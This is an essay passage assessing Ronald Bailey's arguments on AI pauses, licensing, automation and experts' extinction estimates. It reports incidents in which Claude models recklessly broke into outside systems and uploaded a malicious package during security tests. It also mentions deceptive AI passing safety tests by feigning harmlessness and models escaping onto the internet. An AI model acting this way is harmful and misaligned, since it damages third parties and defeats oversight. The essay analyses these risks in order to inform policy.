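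Hanson has a better version of the argument, because he compares forecasts about AI with earlier forecasts about AI. In *AI Risk, Again*, a March 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he recalls that impressive demonstrations had repeatedly made people fear, wrongly, that machines were about to automate all human labor. He also objects to the idea that even a tiny risk of catastrophe justifies a large slowdown. That would make sense if slowing down only postponed the benefits, but Hanson thinks progress is fragile and that a technology held back for long enough may never recover. His example is nuclear power. This is a serious objection to an indefinite ban like Yudkowsky's. A six-month pause on larger training runs seems less likely to do lasting damage, unless it became permanent.

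Some people who take the risk seriously oppose a pause for a different reason. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that enforcing a pause worldwide would require institutions powerful enough to raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, itself an existential risk. One might expect a libertarian to make this argument, and it is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's plan than anything in Bailey's article.

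Bailey's skepticism about foresight also weakens his own argument. If people can't predict what powerful AI will do, they can't predict that it will be safe or that its failures will be small enough to fix.

### Errors that people can survive

Bailey's reliance on trial and error still conflicts with his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, in which he thought that people probably couldn't correct a superintelligence. He never explained whether or why he had changed his mind. GPT-4 is not a superintelligence, but that doesn't resolve the conflict, because the signatories were worried about the systems that would come after it.

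The best reply on Bailey's behalf is that gradual deployment exposes failures while they are small. A company releases a system slightly more capable than the last, millions of people use it, and its faults show up while it is still too weak to do much harm. The company fixes them before building the next system. Laboratory tests alone would miss many of these faults, and a long pause followed by a big jump in capability could be more dangerous than a series of short steps. OpenAI made the same case, adding that a gradual transition gives governments time to regulate.

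For gradual deployment to work, the steps have to stay small. Altman himself expected that even if the transition to superintelligence began slowly, it would go quickly in its final stages, once AI could speed up its own development. The faults of weak systems also have to resemble those of strong ones. A system that can't deceive its testers gives them little practice at catching one that can. And the company has to be willing to stop when it finds something bad, though its competitors may keep going. Gradual deployment is a good way to learn about the next system but is less reliable for learning about a far more capable one.

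Biologists set a precedent in the 1970s for combining a pause with trial and error. They halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to write safety rules. The Future of Life Institute points out that the research then resumed and biotechnology made huge progress. Bailey, who had written a book defending biotechnology, doesn't mention the case. The comparison is imperfect because the biologists were a small scientific community and did not have billions of dollars at stake in being first.

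### Hanson's advice to wait

Bailey took the Hanson quotation from a debate in Reason's May 2023 issue on whether the government should regulate AI. Hanson argued against regulation. He said that software firms already test and monitor their products closely, and that software that goes wrong mostly hurts the firm and its customers, whereas regulation works best when it protects third parties. He thought the possibility that an AI might "foom," or suddenly improve itself enough to conquer the world, was too extreme to worry about much now. His confidence also depended on the assumptions that human-level AI was probably many decades away and that firms don't need to turn their AIs into agents, systems that pursue goals of their own, to make money from them.

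Bailey argued the affirmative in *Debate*, calling for a ban on real-time facial recognition by government agents and warning that the country might otherwise drift into "turnkey totalitarianism." He quoted a United Nations report urging moratoriums on such technology "until it is ensured that their use cannot violate human rights," and commented, "That's a good idea." This standard is the precautionary principle in nearly pure form, and it is stricter than the test in the pause letter.

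He could defend the difference. China was already using cameras to track down protesters, so he was responding to an existing abuse rather than a forecast, and a libertarian has good reason to restrict governments more tightly than private firms. But the difference still shows that he accepts a moratorium when he finds the danger convincing.

### Against an FDA for AI

On May 16, 2023, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, and Bailey published *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* the same day. Altman agreed with a senator that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, was "a great analogy" for the agency he wanted. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, preferred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. Several senators of both parties,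 including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury.

Bailey called this "a terrible idea." He says the NRC has regulated nuclear power "to near death," causing more deaths from pollution and more greenhouse gas emissions. He blames the FDA for the 12 to 15 years it takes a drug to get from the laboratory to patients, and says its delays kill more people than would die if it approved drugs quickly and withdrew the bad ones later.

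Good evidence supports the claim about delay. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) studied a 1992 law that let the agency charge drug companies fees to fund faster reviews. They estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. But companies still needed the FDA's approval under that law, so the study supports faster licensing, not getting rid of licensing. Counting withdrawn drugs also leaves out the harm the agency prevented by keeping other drugs off the market. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed it.

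The claim about nuclear power puts too much of the blame on the regulator. In 2012 the NRC licensed two new reactors in Georgia and two in South Carolina. The Georgia pair entered service about seven years late at more than twice the original budget, and the utilities abandoned the South Carolina pair half built. Safety rules add to such costs, but on these projects so did bad management and suppliers that had lost the skills to build reactors.

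As an alternative, Bailey cites the testimony of Christina Montgomery of IBM, whom he calls "more circumspect" than Altman. She told the senators that existing law covers much of the problem. A company that discriminates in hiring is liable whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, and patients could sue the makers of a medical AI that gave them bad advice. Liability works well for harms of that size, but it works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company can't pay, and it doesn't work at all if nobody is left to sue.

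That gap is the main argument for licensing, since a license applies before the harm. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports that Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He wanted its standards to cover dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto the internet, and also mentioned designing new biological agents. These would harm people who had never bought the product, and by Hanson's own criterion regulation works best in such cases. Altman added that few companies could afford to train the most powerful models, so the agency would have few to watch.

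Bailey, citing Marcus, warns that a few big companies could shape the rules, afford to comply with them and so keep out smaller rivals. Understanding AI raises the same concern and adds that a superintelligent system good at deceiving people could presumably pass its safety test by pretending to be harmless. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had seen this kind of regulatory capture happen. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he writes that broadcast licenses came to protect the companies that held them, and that freely downloadable AI models would escape licensing much as pirate radio stations do. He still wants enforceable standards and a dedicated federal agency, so accepting Bailey's argument about capture does not require accepting that existing law is enough.

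Katherine Mangu-Ward, Reason's editor in chief, also opposed an AI agency in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* (2024), but for different reasons. She says that nobody knows how AI will turn out, and that politicians are no more likely than the experts to work it out. She doesn't claim that the dangers are exaggerated.

### Tests since 2023

Altman dropped his proposal. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, according to a summary quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He still thought that "some policy is good" but had become more worried that it would go too far. Bailey's side won that argument politically, though one executive's change of mind is poor evidence about whether licensing would work. Altman's reversal also fits badly with the suspicion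 that big companies want licenses as protection from competitors. And it weakens Bailey's case for relying on OpenAI's voluntary caution instead of a pause, because the company was now resisting compulsory checks.

State legislators took a middle course between Altman's original proposal and Bailey's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

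These laws support Bailey's view that governments can address the risk without deciding which models may exist. They conflict with Hanson's advice to wait and with the idea that liability and existing law are enough. But they may help developers learn by trial and error, since developers can't learn from a failure that another company keeps to itself.

The technology has changed more than the law. When Bailey wrote that GPT-4 needed outside prompts to reason, hobbyists were already connecting language models to programs that let them plan and act on their own, though Understanding AI found that these didn't work very well. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bailey was right about GPT-4, but the limit he saw lasted only a few years. Hanson's suggestion that firms could profit without building agents may still be true, but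 firms built them anyway.

Some of those agents have since caused the kind of failure that Bailey expected people to learn from. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems during security tests. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions.

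The incidents are good evidence for gradual deployment, because the company found the failures, published them and could correct them before anything irreversible happened. They weaken Hanson's claim that careful testing keeps software safe and that failures mostly hurt the firm and its customers, since the break-ins happened during testing and the systems belonged to outsiders. The models involved also did not try to conceal what they did, and Bailey's method has not yet been tested on a system that hides its mistakes.

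## Jobs, experts' odds of extinction and his writing up to 2026

Bailey has written about AI occasionally. Between his 2016 review of Hanson's book and his 2023 articles on pausing and licensing, he wrote a long article on automation and employment and a feature on government by algorithm, *Can Algorithms Run Things Better Than Humans?* (December 2018). Reason's *Machine Learning* archive also includes his January 2025 article on the Chinese company DeepSeek. By mid-2026, other people were writing most of the magazine's AI coverage.

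### Will robots take the jobs?

Bailey (2017), in *Are Robots Going to Steal Our Jobs?*, sides with economists against technologists. The technologists could point to a 2013 estimate by Oxford researchers that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation within two decades, and to one by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers that put 38 percent at high risk by the early 2030s. Bailey replies that people have worried about this since at least 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because it would make beggars of her subjects. In 1989 an international metalworkers' federation forecast that within 30 years as little as 2 percent of the world's labor force could produce everything people needed, but by 2019 this had proved badly wrong.

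Bailey argues that a business that automates can cut its prices. Customers then either buy more of the product, which takes workers to supply, or spend the savings on something else, which creates jobs there. His best example is cash machines. After 1990, their number in the United States rose from 100,000 to 425,000, but the number of bank tellers also rose, from about 400,000 to 500,000. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches.

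Bailey also reports the economist James Bessen's finding that this stops working once a market matures, because a lower price no longer brings in enough new customers to make up for the labor saved. American factories produced 40 percent more in 2017 than twenty years earlier, with 12.3 million workers instead of 17.3 million. The same has since happened in banking. By 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 350,000 tellers, fewer than in 1990, as customers moved to banking by phone. Bailey's best example therefore stopped holding at about the time he wrote about it, but this doesn't refute his claim, which is about the total number of jobs.

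The evidence on industrial robots supports him better. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that 5.6 American workers lost their jobs for each additional robot, a total of 360,000 to 670,000 jobs since 1990. Bailey compares that total with the 62.5 million people whom American employers hired in 2016. This comparison understates the robots' effect, because 60.1 million people also left jobs that year. Still, even the highest estimate of jobs lost to robots since 1990 is less than a third of the 2.4 million jobs the country gained in 2016 alone. In a study of 17 countries, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that robots hurt low-skilled workers but had no significant effect on overall employment.

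Bailey is less fair to the Oxford researchers. He cites Bessen, who observed that none of the 37 occupations they had identified as fully automatable had been completely automated since. But their forecast covered two decades, and only four years had passed. He had made the same mistake in 2004 with the prediction about rainforest species. Complete automation is also too strict a test, since manufacturing lost five million jobs without disappearing.

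He ends by imagining an economist who travels back to 1900 and tells Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and John D. Rockefeller that farming, mining, construction and manufacturing will shrink from about 70 percent of American jobs to 14 percent. None of them could have said what work everyone else would do. This is a good answer to people who expect mass unemployment because they can't name the new jobs. A fellow libertarian replied in the Libertarian Institute's *Contemplating a Jobless Society* (2017) that Bailey "has history on his side" but that the question still deserved to be taken seriously.

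History is a poorer guide to AGI because, although lower prices would still make people want new things, an AGI could do much of the new work as well. Bailey had already reviewed Barrat's book on AGI and Hanson's on an economy of copied brains, yet the 2017 article has nothing about either, and AI appears in it only once, in a list of promising technologies.

The employment evidence from 2025 is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption of the American labor market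 as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

Both findings fit Bailey's account, in which some workers lose out while total employment holds up. They also fit the early stage of wider job losses, because companies may stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. Both studies came before AI agents could routinely do a day's software work on their own, so they are weak evidence of how today's agents affect jobs.

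### How much growth?

Bailey expected information technology to make Americans richer. He cites a projection by the analysts Michael Mandel and Bret Swanson that spreading it to industries that had been slow to adopt it would raise annual economic growth from 2 percent to 2.7 percent for fifteen years. According to the article, this would raise output per person from $52,000 to $77,000 by 2031. That figure is too high because it applies the whole economy's growth rate to output per person, which assumes no population growth. If the population grows by 0.7 percent a year, the result is about $70,000. The growth forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. The American economy grew about 2.5 percent a year between 2016 and 2024, although immigration and government spending contributed too.

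*Artificial Intelligence Will Be More Economically Consequential than Steam Power Was*, a 2018 Reason article probably by Bailey, cites a bolder estimate from the McKinsey Global Institute, whose researchers expected AI to add 1.2 percentage points to annual world growth through 2030. They credited steam with adding 0.3 points to productivity growth between 1850 and 1910. World growth has stayed near 3 percent since 2018, with no sign of the extra 1.2 points.

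Later forecasts vary widely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published, several mainstream estimates add roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while the most extreme scenario has GDP 32 percent higher by 2030. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives a good reason to expect a smaller effect. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so making all of it free would raise output but could not cause explosive growth. The parts of the economy that AI doesn't speed up would hold back the rest.

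The same reasoning supports Bailey on jobs, since people remain valuable as long as some necessary work still requires them. But it also makes his confidence about employment hard to reconcile with the highest growth forecasts, because growth would be fastest if machines could do nearly everything, and people would then have the least work to sell.

### What experts' odds of extinction are worth

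In 2014 Bailey used Müller and Bostrom's survey to show that experts expected human-level AI soon. He appears to have written no column on the larger surveys since then, or on anyone's estimate of the probability of doom. Among his articles in Reason's *Doom* archive, only the one against a pause is about AI. The estimates still matter to his argument because people who think AI differs from earlier false alarms often cite them.

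In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, estimated various risks and tried to change each other's minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. For a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

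It is unclear which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or so, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. In the 2022 tournament, they expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. An AI reached that standard in 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters on how fast AI improves, but faster progress does not necessarily make AI lethal. The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with, since 42 percent of them had attended meetups on effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

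Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the organizers surveyed the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5 percent with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader asked whether high estimates for AI resulted merely from asking for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

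The biggest survey of AI researchers has similar problems. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2023 and got answers from 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer to one version was 5 percent, which Gizmodo reported under the headline *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. That headline is too narrow, because the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The researchers who ran the survey also warned against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

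About 20,000 people received invitations, but only around one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If others refused for the same reason, the survey overrepresents people worried about that risk, though nobody knows by how much.

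The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a probability usually deserves attention because of the method behind it. Insurers can count past car crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no tested theory of how one would happen. The probability is therefore only somebody's judgment, made to look more precise. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to a forecast that aliens have an 80 percent chance of landing within ten years, which no one would accept without seeing the evidence.

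This is a persuasive reason not to base a law on the difference between 3 and 10 percent. It doesn't show that the risk is small, because it applies equally to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. It also limits how much Bailey's list of failed prophecies can support his case, because he too is trying to find a track record for an event that has none.

Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the tournament, defended the estimates in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that both groups might be wrong, but that their numbers give everyone else a starting point for explaining why they are more or less worried.

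Even a low probability of extinction can justify precaution. Among about eight billion people, a 0.38 percent chance amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a policy that cut the risk by a tenth would save three million lives on average. Few regulators would ignore a danger of that size. But the policy has to actually reduce the risk, and the benefits it delays have to be counted against the lives it saves. Hanson objected to slowing AI down because of those delayed benefits. Bailey could therefore accept the superforecasters' estimate and still oppose a particular measure, but he would have to explain what is wrong with that measure rather than cite Ehrlich's failed predictions.

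### Bailey's latest articles

Bailey's colleagues wrote Reason's main articles against AI doom in 2026. Chilson (2026) complained in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had offered thought experiments instead of the extraordinary evidence they needed. Robby Soave called the fear misguided in *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop*, but warned AI's supporters against paranoia. Steven Greenhut argued in *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?* that measures to slow AI would mostly produce lawsuits. Bailey had accepted an argument much like Yudkowsky and Soares's when he reviewed Bostrom.

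His own most recent article that is clearly about AI is *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?*, from January 27, 2025. DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that anyone could download, and Bailey asked whether it challenged American supremacy. The release suggested that Americans would lose more by pausing alone, and it supported Wheeler's point that downloadable models would escape licensing. But it also poses a problem for trial and error, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in such a model can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

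Bailey may also have written Reason's *Can This AI Predict How You Will Die?* (2026), since he often covers medicine. It is about Delphi-2M, a model trained on the health records of more than 400,000 people. In June 2026 Reason published his articles on Thomas Jefferson, Google's plan to release mosquitoes, and a sports event for athletes who use performance-enhancing drugs.

He returned to predictions of doom on November 13, 2026, when Reason published his column *Human Extinction Scheduled for…Huh, How About That? Today!* In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had given that date for doomsday in a paper in Science. They had fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. Each doubling on their curve took less time than the one before, so the population reached infinity on a definite date. Under ordinary exponential growth, a population doubles at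 regular intervals and never becomes infinite. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster's paper allowed an error of five and a half years either way. The curve was fairly accurate for a while. It gives nearly 7 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, but more than 25 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion. Growth had started to slow in the late 1960s as families had fewer children.

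Von Foerster's failed forecast is more like the case for an intelligence explosion than Ehrlich's predictions of famine are. In both, growth feeds on itself and keeps speeding up, and von Foerster wrongly assumed that nothing would interrupt it. A self-improving AI could also run into limits, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take. But von Foerster's doomsday required an impossibly large population, whereas an AI would only have to become able to overpower people before it reached its limits.
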